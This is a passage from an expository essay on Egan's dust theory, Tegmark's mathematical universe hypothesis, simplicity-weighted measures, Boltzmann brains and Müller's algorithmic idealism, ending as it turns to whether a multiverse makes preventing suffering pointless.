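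Counting possible histories shows that order is rare. If we write a world's whole history as a string of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible strings. If the world has laws, a program much shorter than n digits can produce its history, just as "start in A and follow the table" replaced a year's worth of letters. But there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs with fewer than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten digits. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ can be shortened by more than a hundred. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) concludes from this kind of counting that almost all universes are irregular. In most of them, knowing the past doesn't help predict the future.

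Many irregular strings contain no observers, so nobody experiences them. But an observer needs order only in a small part of the world, perhaps a brain, a body and a warm room. The digits that describe everything else could take any values, and very few of the possible combinations follow the laws that hold in the room.

### Why the objection applies to Tegmark too

Tegmark's structures are more restricted than dust, since each needs a precise definition. But a precise definition can include exceptions. We could define a machine that follows the three-state table for a million ticks and then goes through an arbitrary list of states. Similarly, for any structure that contains our history up to tonight, others match it until then and continue differently. According to the mathematical universe hypothesis (MUH), they all exist.

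The physicist Cristi Stoica argues in *And the math will set you free* (2015) that any consistent world, however messy, matches some mathematical structure. If a list of every truth about a world contains no contradictions, some structure makes the same list true. Stoica concludes that the MUH makes no predictions by itself, which undermines Tegmark's claim that it predicts further regularities in nature.

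In 1998, Tegmark gave every structure equal weight and explained the laws of physics by what observers require, which he summed up as "Cogito, ergo lex" ("I think, therefore there is law"). He argued that observers can exist only in structures that are complex, stable and predictable enough for thinking to be useful. For example, they must be able to infer that an empty desk will probably stay empty for the next second.

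This does explain some features of our world. Tegmark once believed that the three dimensions of space refuted his theory, because space could have any higher number of dimensions and a typical observer should live in one of those spaces. He changed his mind when he worked out for himself that atoms can't exist in more than three dimensions, a result Paul Ehrenfest had already found.

But this approach explains only as much order as observers need, and Egan objects that we see more. Thinking would be just as useful to us if a galaxy a billion light years away obeyed different laws. The laws also wouldn't need to last. If desks started turning into elephants tomorrow, people would still have evolved and thought successfully until then.

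Critics objected that some of Tegmark's universes would contain miracles, such as water turning into wine. Tegmark replied in 2007 that the known laws of physics already allow such events, though with tiny probabilities. He also thought it far from obvious that other structures combine frequent miracles with enough regularity for observers to evolve. Such structures seem easy to define, judging by the machine whose table fails after a million ticks. It is harder to tell whether they are common, because it is unclear what "common" means in an infinite collection.

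### Why counting fails

Half of the whole numbers seem to be odd, because odd and even numbers alternate in the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. We can also list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every number still appears exactly once, but two-thirds now seem to be odd.

The physicist Alan Guth uses this example in *Eternal inflation and its implications* to explain a difficulty in cosmology. Inflation is a period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. In many versions of the theory it never stops everywhere, so it produces infinitely many "pocket universes". The fraction of pockets with a given property is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. Listing the pockets in the order they form doesn't help, because observers can disagree about which of two formed first.

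Cosmologists call this the measure problem. A measure is a rule that gives weights to worlds or observers to determine what an observer should expect to see. One could, for instance, count only what happens before some cutoff time and then move the cutoff later and later. In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011), Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin discuss the objection that the cutoff's effect never fades, because a fixed fraction of observers are still alive when it arrives, however late it is. Tegmark wrote in *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) that, strictly speaking, inflation can't make any testable predictions until someone solves the measure problem. Janssen still describes it as unsolved in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026).

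The same trick works on the Level IV multiverse, Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures. Suppose it contains infinitely many orderly worlds and infinitely many chaotic ones, but only as many worlds in total as there are whole numbers. We can then list every world by repeating a pattern of a thousand orderly worlds followed by one chaotic world. Only one world in 1,001 seems to be chaotic on this list, but a different order could reverse the proportions. Egan's "billions of times more" is therefore correct for histories of any fixed length but has no definite meaning for the whole infinite collection.

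This makes Egan's objection less precise, but it doesn't help Tegmark. He says the MUH is testable because we should expect our universe to be fairly typical of those with observers like us. Without a measure, no universe is typical or untypical, and an orderly one is no less surprising than before.

In reply to Tegmark's 1998 paper, Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the measure can't give every structure equal weight. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity, and any list of zero weights, even an infinite one, adds up to zero.

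### Giving simpler worlds more weight

Tegmark suggested such a measure in 2007. His computable universe hypothesis restricts the MUH to computable structures, so a finite string of bits can define each one. Putting "0." in front of the string gives the start of a binary number between 0 and 1. The structure's weight is the fraction of all such numbers that begin that way. For example, the numbers that begin 0.101 in binary run from 0.625 to 0.75, so the string 101 has weight one-eighth. In general, a string of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ.

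A world that takes 100 bits to define then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a world that takes 110 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰. The simpler world has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. Adding an arbitrary exception to a world's laws makes its definition longer and so reduces its weight.

Schmidhuber had already proposed something similar for programs. He imagines a Great Programmer whose computer runs every possible program in turns, much like Marchal's universal dovetailer. Each program's output is the history of a universe, written in 0s, 1s and commas, and the digits between two commas give the state of that universe at one moment. The first program gets half the computer's time, the next a quarter, and so on.

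The weight of a history is the probability of producing it by guessing a program one symbol at a time, and doesn't depend on these shares of time. Schmidhuber's programs use three symbols, so a program of n symbols has probability (1/3)ⁿ. With two symbols, this would be 2⁻ⁿ. If several programs produce the same history, their probabilities add up, but the shortest ones account for most of the total. Schmidhuber concludes that a short program probably runs our universe, and that we may hope the universe will stay regular.

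Both proposals use the same arithmetic, but Schmidhuber applies it to programs that compute a history one state at a time, while Tegmark applies it to strings that define the relations in a timeless structure. Tegmark is also more tentative, since he isn't sure that the Level IV multiverse needs a measure at all.

### What happens if the laws stop?

Comparing one simple world with one complicated world leaves out how many complicated worlds there are. Suppose that a world's laws take 100 bits to state. Other worlds obey the same laws up to a certain moment and then continue with random bits. To define one of these, we need the 100 bits for the laws, some more bits to say where they stop (say 20), and the random bits themselves:

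| What happens | Number of worlds | Bits to define each | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laws never stop | 1 | 100 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| The laws stop and 10 random bits follow | 2¹⁰ | 130 | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ |
| The laws stop and 1,000 random bits follow | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,120 | 2⁻¹¹²⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ |

Each extra random bit halves the weight of a world but doubles the number of worlds, so their total weight stays the same. However much chaos follows, only the 20 bits that specify where the laws stop reduce the disorderly worlds' combined weight, making it about a million times smaller than the lawful world's. Schmidhuber proves a related result for one of his measures. The total weight of universes above a given level of complexity doesn't shrink to zero as that level rises, so an observer has some chance of living in one of the most complex universes.

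We can roughly estimate how likely the laws are to fail from the number of bits needed to specify when they stop, measuring time in seconds. The universe is about 14 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so it takes about 59 bits to pick out one second of its history. The chance that the laws fail in a particular second is then about 2⁻⁵⁹. A century has about three billion seconds, so the chance that they fail in the next hundred years is about one in 180 million.

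The chance that the laws fail eventually is much higher. There are 2⁵⁹ seconds that take 59 bits to pick out, and the worlds whose laws fail at one of those seconds together have roughly the same weight as the world whose laws never fail. The measure therefore makes it unlikely that laws will fail soon, which is enough to account for what we see, even though it doesn't make eventual failure rare.

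It also has odd consequences. Most seconds take about 59 bits to specify, but second number 2⁵⁹, a little over four billion years from now, has a very short description. The laws are therefore much more likely to fail in that second than in the one before, although nothing else distinguishes the two.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter studies these weights as a method of prediction and derives an upper limit on the chance that a lawful sequence breaks its pattern at step n. The limit is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, where K(n), the algorithmic complexity of n, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces n. But the limit also includes a factor that grows with the complexity of the laws. For laws of 100 bits, this factor is about 2²⁰⁰, so the limit is uninformative unless n takes more than about 200 bits to specify.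 The real chance may be far lower, but this result doesn't prove that it is.

The long-run results are stronger. Hutter shows in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that if a program could generate a sequence, the probability these weights give to its correct continuation approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer. This happens because a long lawful past rules out every world whose laws would already have failed. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter add in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that a relatively short stretch of the sequence is often enough. So simplicity weights would largely answer Egan's objection if someone could justify using them.

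### The weights depend on the language

A definition's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose world P takes 100 bits to define and world Q takes 110. A second language could abbreviate Q's definition to five bits and add one bit to the start of every other definition. P would then take 101 bits, and Q would outweigh it by a factor of 2⁹⁶.

Schmidhuber thinks that the choice of language, or in his case computer, doesn't matter much. A fixed translation program can convert programs for one computer into programs for another, so the lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. The two sets of weights therefore differ by at most a constant factor, however long the history is.

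In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) explain why this is a strong result. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is about 400 million times more likely than a fair coin to land heads a thousand times in a row, and this ratio keeps growing with longer runs. The ratio between the weights from two general-purpose computers, however, never exceeds a fixed limit. Müller, who bases his own theory on such weights, accepts only predictions that don't depend on the choice of computer.

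The fixed limit can be enormous, though. With a translator of 1,000 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Claims about what happens in the long run don't depend on the choice of language, but whether a particular 100-bit world outweighs a particular 110-bit one can. The number of bits needed to specify when the laws stop also depends on the language. If a language has a one-bit name for midnight tonight, a world whose laws fail at midnight is nearly as heavy as one whose laws never fail.

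Most people would call that language unnatural, and a scientist who only wants a sensible method of prediction can refuse to use it. Refusing is harder for Tegmark, because he defines a structure as what remains after we remove the arbitrary features of its descriptions, and the length of a description is one of those features. He acknowledges this as a major concern and says there is no obvious candidate for the right way to represent structures as strings.

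Tegmark also points out that many strings can define the same structure, and that it may matter whether we count every string or count the structure only once. No general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function, so we can't always tell which strings define the same structure. Finite structures don't have this problem, because a program can compare their tables.

### Can one world exist more than another?

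Even with an agreed language, it is unclear what the weights measure. Tegmark holds that physical existence is mathematical existence. Mathematical existence doesn't seem to come in degrees. The number 1,000,000 is easier to describe than 7,305,918, but it doesn't exist more. If simple worlds exist more, that is a further fact about them, and the MUH was supposed to need no further facts about which structures are real. Tegmark himself doubts that running a simulation on a computer would make it exist "more" if it already exists in Level IV.

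Schmidhuber's account does allow for such degrees. A real computer can spend more time on some programs than on others, and a real random process can be more likely to choose short programs than long ones. But these weights come from hardware outside the universe, so they can't explain why minds that exist without hardware would have orderly experiences.

Another option is to treat the weights as a guide to belief, which would make them a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. This avoids degrees of existence, but it no longer explains why we see order. People in a world whose laws are about to fail could use the same principle to expect order to continue, and they would be wrong. If their world is just as real as ours, our having good reason to expect order doesn't explain why we got it.

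### Disorder inside simple worlds

A simple world can contain complicated ones. The universal dovetailer is a short program, so it gets a large weight. But if the computational theory of mind is true, the experiences Standish expects the dovetailer to produce include those of people whose surroundings dissolve into noise. Schmidhuber notes that some of his universes contain Great Programmers who run all universes again, and that this nesting can continue forever.

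Giving a whole structure a weight of 2⁻ⁿ doesn't determine what its inhabitants should expect to see, and our own universe may have this problem too. Tegmark suggests that it could take 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe everything we can observe, but only about a thousand to describe the infinite space that contains our region and all others with the same laws. Almost all of the detail we see comes from our location in that space, so we still need another measure for the observers inside it.

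Schmidhuber has a possible remedy, which he calls the speed prior. It gives less weight to histories that take longer to compute. A world inside a simulation inside another simulation would presumably take a long time to reach, so it would count for little. The speed prior also leads to some surprising predictions:

- Events that look random, such as the moment when a neutron decays, really follow a pattern that a short and fast program generates.
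- The chance that the universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

Schmidhuber suspected nobody had found such patterns in particle decay because nobody had looked for them systematically. Finding one would be important evidence for his view. But Tegmark can't easily use the speed prior, because he thinks a structure can exist without anything computing it, so it is hard to see why the time a computation would take should affect what anyone experiences.

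### Boltzmann brains

Egan's problem also has a version in ordinary cosmology. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the order in the observable universe began as a chance fluctuation from a more disordered state. Arthur Eddington later pointed out that the same reasoning applies to smaller fluctuations, including one just large enough to produce an observer who has a brief coherent thought. According to *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), such fluctuations are exponentially more likely than one that produces the whole observable universe.

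The larger an ordered arrangement is, the less likely it is to form by chance. Ten tossed coins all land heads about once in a thousand attempts, but a hundred coins do so only about once in 10³⁰. A brain requires far fewer coincidences than a planet full of people, so it is far more likely to form by chance. Physicists call a brain that forms this way, complete with false memories, a Boltzmann brain.

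Janssen explains how these brains could outnumber us. If the universe keeps expanding at an accelerating rate, its stars will burn out and its black holes will evaporate, but empty space will stay slightly above absolute zero. That is warm enough for objects to eventually appear by chance, including a brain that believes it lives in a world full of people and has just eaten a sandwich. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, whereas the number of Boltzmann brains would grow without limit. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, says the main reason is that ordinary observers seem to need a nearby star, so they can exist only for a limited time.

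We can't rule out being Boltzmann brains by looking around. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) notes that whole people, worlds and even galaxies can also appear through chance fluctuations. In a universe where fluctuations dominate, most observers who infer from their orderly surroundings and consistent memories that they aren't fluctuations are wrong.

The best-known reply is that believing one is a Boltzmann brain undermines the evidence for that belief. People accept a cosmological theory because of observations that they remember or have read about. If the theory implies that they are probably Boltzmann brains, then their memories of this evidence are probably false, and they have no reason to accept the theory. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that they can't be both true and justifiably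 believed.

This argument shows that we can't use a theory that predicts many Boltzmann brains as evidence that our own memories are false. It doesn't prove that we aren't Boltzmann brains, because a brain that formed by chance a moment ago could go through the same reasoning. It also doesn't prove that the theory is false, because a theory could be true even if nobody could have good reason to believe it.

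Page agrees that such theories are cognitively unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. Bayesian reasoning compares how probable each theory makes our observations. Suppose we initially consider two theories equally likely. Under the first, a tenth of all observations are as orderly as ours. Under the second, most observations belong to Boltzmann brains with jumbled experiences, and only one in a million is this orderly. After observing that our experience is orderly, we should favour the first theory by 100,000 to 1.

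This method has the advantage of using order as evidence, as Egan does. But it needs those fractions, and an infinite universe has no definite fractions until someone chooses a measure. Page himself says the probabilities are hard to calculate. Carroll also thinks the real problem is the Boltzmann brains that are locally identical to ordinary observers, and that choosing a convenient probability distribution doesn't get rid of them. Müller would stop counting observers and use algorithmic probability to work out what each should expect next.

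The dust theory seems to be cognitively unstable too. If every chance arrangement of dust is real, and most arrangements containing Durham's present state of mind have no orderly past, then he probably never carried out the experiments that convinced him, so he can't trust his reasons for believing the theory. This isn't a refutation on purely logical grounds, and Egan says he hasn't heard a convincing one.

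Boltzmann brains are a harder problem for the MUH than for ordinary cosmology. A cosmologist whose model predicts mostly Boltzmann brains can discard the model. Tegmark can also reject it as a description of our universe, but if it defines a consistent structure of the kind he allows, he must accept that the structure exists. Some of the brains in it would have exactly the memories you have now. Giving more weight to simple structures may not help, because a universe that expands forever and is almost always empty could have a very short description.

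## What would carry a stream on after its hardware stops?

Durham expects his Copy's experience to continue in Elysium after the computer that launched it stops. He could be wrong even if the next state under Elysium's rules exists somewhere in the dust and is conscious, because that state might belong to somebody else who merely remembers being the Copy. No signal passes to it from the last state the computer produces, so something other than a physical link would have to make it the Copy's next experience.

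Perhaps nothing would carry the stream on, and the question is empty. Perhaps it is enough that a later experience carries on the memories and character of an earlier one, as the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests. Or there might be a law that gives each possible next experience a probability.

### Is there a fact about what comes next?

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) begins with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan and simulate them after death. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor dismisses this as a "non-question", seeing nothing to be uncertain about beyond the facts that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Asking the simulated patient wouldn't help, because they would say "yes" even if the original patient's experience had ended.

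Caroline Jones and the physicist Markus Müller argue in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that ordinary physics can't settle such questions. They imagine a machine that duplicates a woman called Freya in her sleep. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before the duplication, Freya wonders how likely she is to see green. Outside observers will find one copy in each room every time, so any probability from 0 to 1 fits everything they could observe.

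The answer of one-half, which seems natural, comes from a principle of indifference defended by the philosopher Adam Elga, not from physics. The principle has odd results. Suppose that Freya and her colleague Wigner sleep in a laboratory while somebody tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the machine duplicates Freya but not Wigner. In a thousand such laboratories, about 500 Freyas would wake after tails and 1,000 after heads. By the principle, Freya should therefore give tails a probability of one-third, while Wigner should give it one-half. A 66-cent ticket that pays a dollar for heads is then a good bet for her but a bad one for him, even though they know the same facts.

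The principle also fails if there are infinitely many copies, just as equal weights failed for infinitely many structures. If every ordering of the dust is real, Durham's Copy may have infinitely many continuations, in which case the principle can't be used to calculate his odds.

The doctor could take this as a sign that the question was empty. Müller finds that absurd. Freya can go through with the experiment and will see some colour, so he thinks there must be something to say about which colour she should expect. But his argument assumes that the experiment has a single outcome for Freya. The doctor can reply that it has two outcomes, one for each copy, and that there is no further fact for a probability to describe.

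### Parfit and too many successors

Parfit's best-known example is teletransportation. A machine records all your cells, destroys them and sends the blueprint to a space station, where another machine builds an exact replica. Some people think there must be a definite answer to whether you survive, perhaps because they believe each person has a soul that either makes the trip or doesn't. Parfit preferred the bundle theory, on which a person is a series of mental states with enough continuity between them. Once we know how the replica's states relate to yours, there may be no further fact about whether it is you. He concluded that "being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival".

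Continuity handles Freya's case better than identity does, because one person can be continuous with two successors. If she were identical to both the copy in the blue room and the copy in the green room, the two copies would be identical to each other, yet they go on to lead different lives.

Durham can appeal to this because t remembers the Copy's whole life, but if the dust contains t, its memories match the Copy's only by coincidence. The replica has your memories because you had them first, and the blueprint physically links it to you. Someone who thinks continuity requires memories to have the right cause will say the Copy has no successor once the computer stops.

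If coincidence is enough, the Copy has too many successors. In their debate about the external world, McQueen and Müller consider a person reading a sentence. In one possible next state, the person reads the next sentence; in another, they reread the first one; in another, they throw the paper down. All three fit the reader's memories equally well. Similarly, among the states that contain memories of the Copy's life, there are some in which the Copy sees Elysium running normally, some in which it sees Elysium dissolving into noise, and some in which it is on a couch in Sydney. Parfit's view gives Durham no reason to expect one of these more than another.

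### Self states and a law that links them

Müller tries to supply the missing probabilities. His theory, algorithmic idealism, has two postulates:

1. At any moment you are a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes your present experiences and all your memories, conscious or not. Everything there is to say about your past and future depends on this pattern alone.
2. Your present self state, x, gives way to a different one, y. The chance of each y is what a universal method of induction, one that works in a very wide range of possible worlds, would predict from a complete description of x.

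Functionalists often say that a person is a pattern, but they usually add that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place. Müller drops the second claim. He thinks that if several brains share your pattern, asking which one you are is like asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right.

The observer doesn't have to predict anything. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect is too simple to expect anything, but its nervous system may contain enough information about the edge for an ideal predictor to expect a fall. If so, the insect is likely to fall next.

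The postulates leave open which patterns and which method of induction to use. Müller fills these gaps with a simple version called the bit model, in which a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s and each step adds one digit. The chance of the next digit comes from weights like Schmidhuber's, with a program of n digits counting for 2⁻ⁿ. The algorithmic probability of a string is the chance that a general-purpose computer, given a program chosen by coin tosses, prints output that begins with that string. Apart from a small correction for programs that stop printing, the chance that digit b follows string x is then:

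P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Suppose your state is 0101010101, and only two programs on an imaginary computer print strings that begin this way. A 5-digit program prints 01 over and over, and a 12-digit program prints the same ten digits and then a 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, so the chance that your next digit is 0 is 128/129, or about 99%. A real general-purpose computer would have infinitely many such programs, but the shortest ones would still tend to affect the prediction most.

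Like other simplicity weights, these chances depend on the choice of computer, and Müller doesn't think there is a naturally preferred one. Newton's physics gives definite outcomes and quantum theory gives definite probabilities, but the bit model gives a separate set of probabilities for each general-purpose computer, so he accepts only predictions that all the sets share.

### How a lawful world appears

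Hutter's results show that such weights eventually predict any series of digits that a program generates. In Müller's bit model, by contrast, no hidden process generates the observer's digits. The prediction rule itself sets the probability of each one. Müller proves that the digits can still come to follow a law. For any probabilistic law that a program can compute, there is a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ that the probabilities the rule sets will converge to those the law gives, where K is the length of the shortest program for the law.

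The two-program example shows how this can happen. After ten alternating digits, another 0 is very likely. If a 0 does come next, the 12-digit program no longer fits and only the alternating one remains. From then on, the rule preserves a pattern that arose by chance, and on that computer the pattern can never break. The law may also be simple when the results are not, as with the rule "toss a fair coin each time".

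Müller calls the result an external world because a program that generates the law usually computes much more than the observer's digits. The observer can predict their next digits by working out what the rest of the computation is doing, much as people predict pain when they see a falling brick. Tracing the computation backwards leads to a simple starting state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. He regards the program as a mathematical object that happens to describe the observer's future well, and he doesn't think anything has to run it.

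Müller's theorem proves only that every computable law has some chance of taking hold, and that the guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler laws. For a law that takes 100 binary digits to state, that minimum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The real chance might be much higher, but Müller doesn't know whether an observer is certain to end up with some computable law. He also hasn't proved that nearly all observers will see a simple world.

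Another of Müller's theorems applies to any single regularity that a program can check. If the regularity has held at every step so far, the chance that it holds at the next step approaches 1 as the steps go on. This applies even to odd regularities, such as "the last digit is 1 before step N and 0 from then on". Until step N, this regularity and the simpler "the last digit is 1" have both held at every step. He expects the simpler one to hold at step N because the chance approaches 1 sooner for simpler regularities.

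Müller also has to explain why two people share a world, since in his theory each person's future depends only on their own state. Suppose your world's laws make it nearly certain that you will see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. Your friend's own chance of seeing it could, in principle, be different. Müller proves that the two chances converge as your friend's state grows, provided your friend survives and never forgets anything. He argues that they will already be close if your friend's state contains much more information than is needed to specify your world's laws and your friend's place in it. A very simple creature might not meet this condition, in which case you could watch it do one thing while it most probably experienced another.

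### Switching off the simulation

Müller applies this to a simulated woman called Charlie, whose world runs on a desktop computer without any input from outside. Her state contains plenty of evidence for the laws of her world, so induction predicts that she will go on experiencing it. Switching off the computer doesn't change her state, so it has almost no effect on her chances of continuing to experience that world. Müller calls such a simulation "more of a 'movie' than a 'zoo'", meaning that it displays Charlie's world but doesn't keep her experience going.

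If the owner of a simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house, the Charlie on the screen will be astonished. But nothing in her earlier state suggested that a rabbit would appear, so her most likely next experience doesn't include one. Müller holds that the astonished Charlie is just as conscious and remembers the same life, but she is a very unlikely continuation of the Charlie the owner had been watching.

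Müller notes the parallel with *Permutation City*, and his theory partly supports Durham. Elysium takes no input after its launch, and its automaton follows a simple rule, so on this theory Durham was right to want a world with a single set of laws. The theory might even give the launch a purpose, because the first moments on a computer give the Copy memories of Elysium, which are then inductive evidence that Elysium will continue.

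However, the starting state also contains a city, libraries and sixteen rich clients, which take many digits to describe. Müller warns his dying patient that a complicated paradise designed for one person's needs probably won't come next. Durham's Copy also has a lifetime of memories of Earth, and waking up on Earth as a deluded man might be the simpler continuation. Nobody can calculate which continuation is likelier, because no program can compute algorithmic probabilities exactly.

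Müller advises the patient to "be hopeful". He adds that the company's fee may have been unnecessary, since the simulated world exists mathematically whatever the company does.

Ordinary death raises the same issue. Müller imagines a meteorite that has a 99% chance of hitting an observer called Bob. If it hits, another observer, Alice, sees him die. But every state in the bit model has a next state, so Bob's experience goes on in some form. The model also implies that he remembers everything, which Müller suspects is a flaw in the model rather than a fact about death. He thinks a better version might have Bob lose most of his memory and start again somewhere else. But if nothing of Bob's memory or character survives, Parfit would find no continuity between the two states, and it is hard to see what makes the new one Bob's.

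### Betting against Boltzmann brains

Suppose a universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains that have formed by chance in exactly his present state. If Bob thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, he should expect his surroundings to dissolve at any moment. Müller says Bob should never bet on this, however many such brains there are. He argues that Bob's next experience depends on his present state, not on how many copies of it exist, and that a state full of memories of an orderly planet makes more order likely.

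Müller explains informally that the noise a Boltzmann brain encounters has nothing to do with its memories, so it can only be described digit by digit. This makes each particular burst of noise very unlikely. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible bursts of 100 binary digits, so the improbability of each one doesn't make noise unlikely overall. Their total probability is small because specifying that order ends now takes extra information, as with worlds whose laws fail. Müller's rule therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as other simplicity weights.

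Kelvin McQueen, the realist in the 2026 exchange, raises a different objection. If the insect's state contains signs of the table's edge, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of the hot chaos around it, perhaps in the outer layers of its cortex. An ideal predictor could then foresee that the brain would disintegrate, and its chance of doing so would be high.

Müller replies that almost all Boltzmann brains have states unrelated to their surroundings, because the two arise independently by chance. This is a good reply to cosmologists who count brains, but it is less helpful to someone wondering what to expect, since people know only the conscious part of their own state. Müller's law gives probabilities for complete states, and he agrees that he needs to say more about how to apply it with partial knowledge.

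### Starting from worlds or from states

Algorithmic idealism has much in common with the mathematical universe hypothesis (MUH). Müller treats self states as abstract patterns that all exist mathematically, and denies that physical existence is something a pattern could have or lack. But Tegmark begins with an external world that doesn't depend on observers, whereas Müller begins with observers' states and treats worlds as useful descriptions of how those states tend to change.

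| | Dust theory | MUH | Algorithmic idealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ingredient | Scattered states | Whole structures | Self states |
| What links one moment to the next? | Their contents fit together | Relations inside a structure | A law of chance |
| Where is the observer? | In every suitable ordering | At some place in a structure | Nowhere, except as a manner of speaking |

For Tegmark, Durham's next experience is whatever comes next in the structure he belongs to. But many structures contain the same present state, so Durham can't tell which future is his, and the MUH needs a measure to assign probabilities to his possible futures. Müller doesn't need weights for worlds or a separate rule for locating observers inside them, but he adds a law that doesn't follow from the existence of the patterns. All the strings in the bit model would still exist if the chances of moving between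 them were different, or if there were no such chances.

### Chances of what?

McQueen argues that these chances make no sense until Müller explains who or what moves from one state to another. If a self moves, the states are empty until a self occupies them. In McQueen's example, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Müller's law might give the patient about a 50% chance of moving into each half. If one self moves into one half, the other half apparently has no self, and nobody could tell which is which. Likewise, a relative's self might move into a Boltzmann brain's state while you were talking to them, and you would then be talking to a body with no self.

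Alternatively, a self may be only a series of connected states, as in the bundle theory. McQueen thinks this requires a physical world, because abstract strings have no positions in space or time to connect them. One could instead connect each state to its most probable successor, but then nothing improbable could happen to anyone, and the divided patient would have no such successor.

Müller answers that his theory contains no selves, only states. If somebody duplicates a woman called Alice, then duplicates every resulting woman, and continues for ten rounds in total, there are 1,024 women at the end. He holds that if Alice's state and theirs are all of the conscious kind, every one of them is conscious, and that before the experiment Alice still has a definite chance of becoming each one. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing about what its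 probabilities mean.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare the results with the predicted frequencies, but an outsider who repeats Alice's experiment will find all 1,024 women every time. Müller concedes in the exchange that this makes his case harder and that the meaning of the chances needs more work. If all the women exist and are equally conscious, it is unclear what distinguishes the likelier ones from the others. The same puzzle arises for the MUH when some worlds have more weight than others.

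Even if the chances make sense, they don't determine who survives. In the revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki (2026) points out that two realisations of one self state can have the same future chances without being the same person. Anyone who says that an uploaded mind is literally the original needs a separate theory of personal identity.

### Can anyone check the theory?

No outsider can check whether Charlie's experience continues after the computer stops. In the novel, Durham answers that the Copy could check from inside, but finding itself in Elysium with memories of the launch would be weak evidence that its stream had continued. Any theory on which that state exists and is conscious implies that it has those memories, whether or not it is the same stream that ran on the computer.

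Müller thinks that if his law agrees with physics in ordinary cases, we have more reason to trust it in cases that nobody else can check. In the bit model, the theorems guarantee this agreement if physical processes are computable. But they would also guarantee agreement with almost any other computable physics, so the agreement is only weak evidence. A physical process that no program could simulate would count against the model.

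Quantum theory could provide a better test. Müller has sketched how his approach might produce some quantum effects, but Sienicki judges that these results rest on substantial assumptions and fall well short of deriving quantum theory. If a complete version of the approach predicted the statistics of quantum experiments without assuming them, that would be impressive evidence for it.

A complete version would also have to let observers forget. In the bit model, every state contains a full record of all earlier ones, which isn't true of people. Müller regards this as a side effect of the mathematics he borrowed and is working on a replacement. Sienicki therefore separates what Müller has proved for the bit model from what he expects of the theory in general. The claims about simulations and Boltzmann brains depend on whether similar theorems hold once forgetting is possible.

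Müller says that neither physics nor algorithmic idealism directly addresses whether someone will feel joy next, or be conscious at all, which is what Durham cares about most. You are in some self state even under anaesthetic, so a next state doesn't guarantee a next experience. Müller does hold that if you are conscious, your consciousness is a property of your self state, which he takes to be an abstract pattern that needs no physical world. This amounts to claiming that structure alone is enough for experience. Durham could use Müller's law to work out which state to expect next only if that claim is already true, and the law gives him no new reason to believe it.

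## If every experience exists anyway, does it matter what we do?

If the states Durham hopes his Copy will reach exist whether or not he launches Elysium, then so does every state of misery that anyone could be in. Suppose you see a child drowning in a pond. One structure contains a child just like this one, whom somebody just like you pulls out. Another contains such a child whom nobody pulls out. You can wade in or walk on, but reality will contain both children either way. The argument for indifference generalises this:

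1. Every possible life exists as part of some mathematical structure, and the people living those lives have experiences.
2. Nobody's actions affect which structures exist.
3. So no action adds suffering to reality as a whole or removes any from it.
4. The only reason to prevent suffering is to reduce the total amount.
5. So there is no reason to prevent suffering.

The first two claims follow from Tegmark's Level IV multiverse if structure is enough for experience. The fourth is an ethical claim, and it is the one Lewis rejects in the best-known reply.

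If every structure exists, the total amount of suffering would have been the same whatever people did. This doesn't follow merely from the future being fixed. In a single block universe, the total never changes either, but it depends partly on what people do. If you had walked past a drowning child instead of rescuing them, reality would have contained one more drowned child.

### A window on existing suffering

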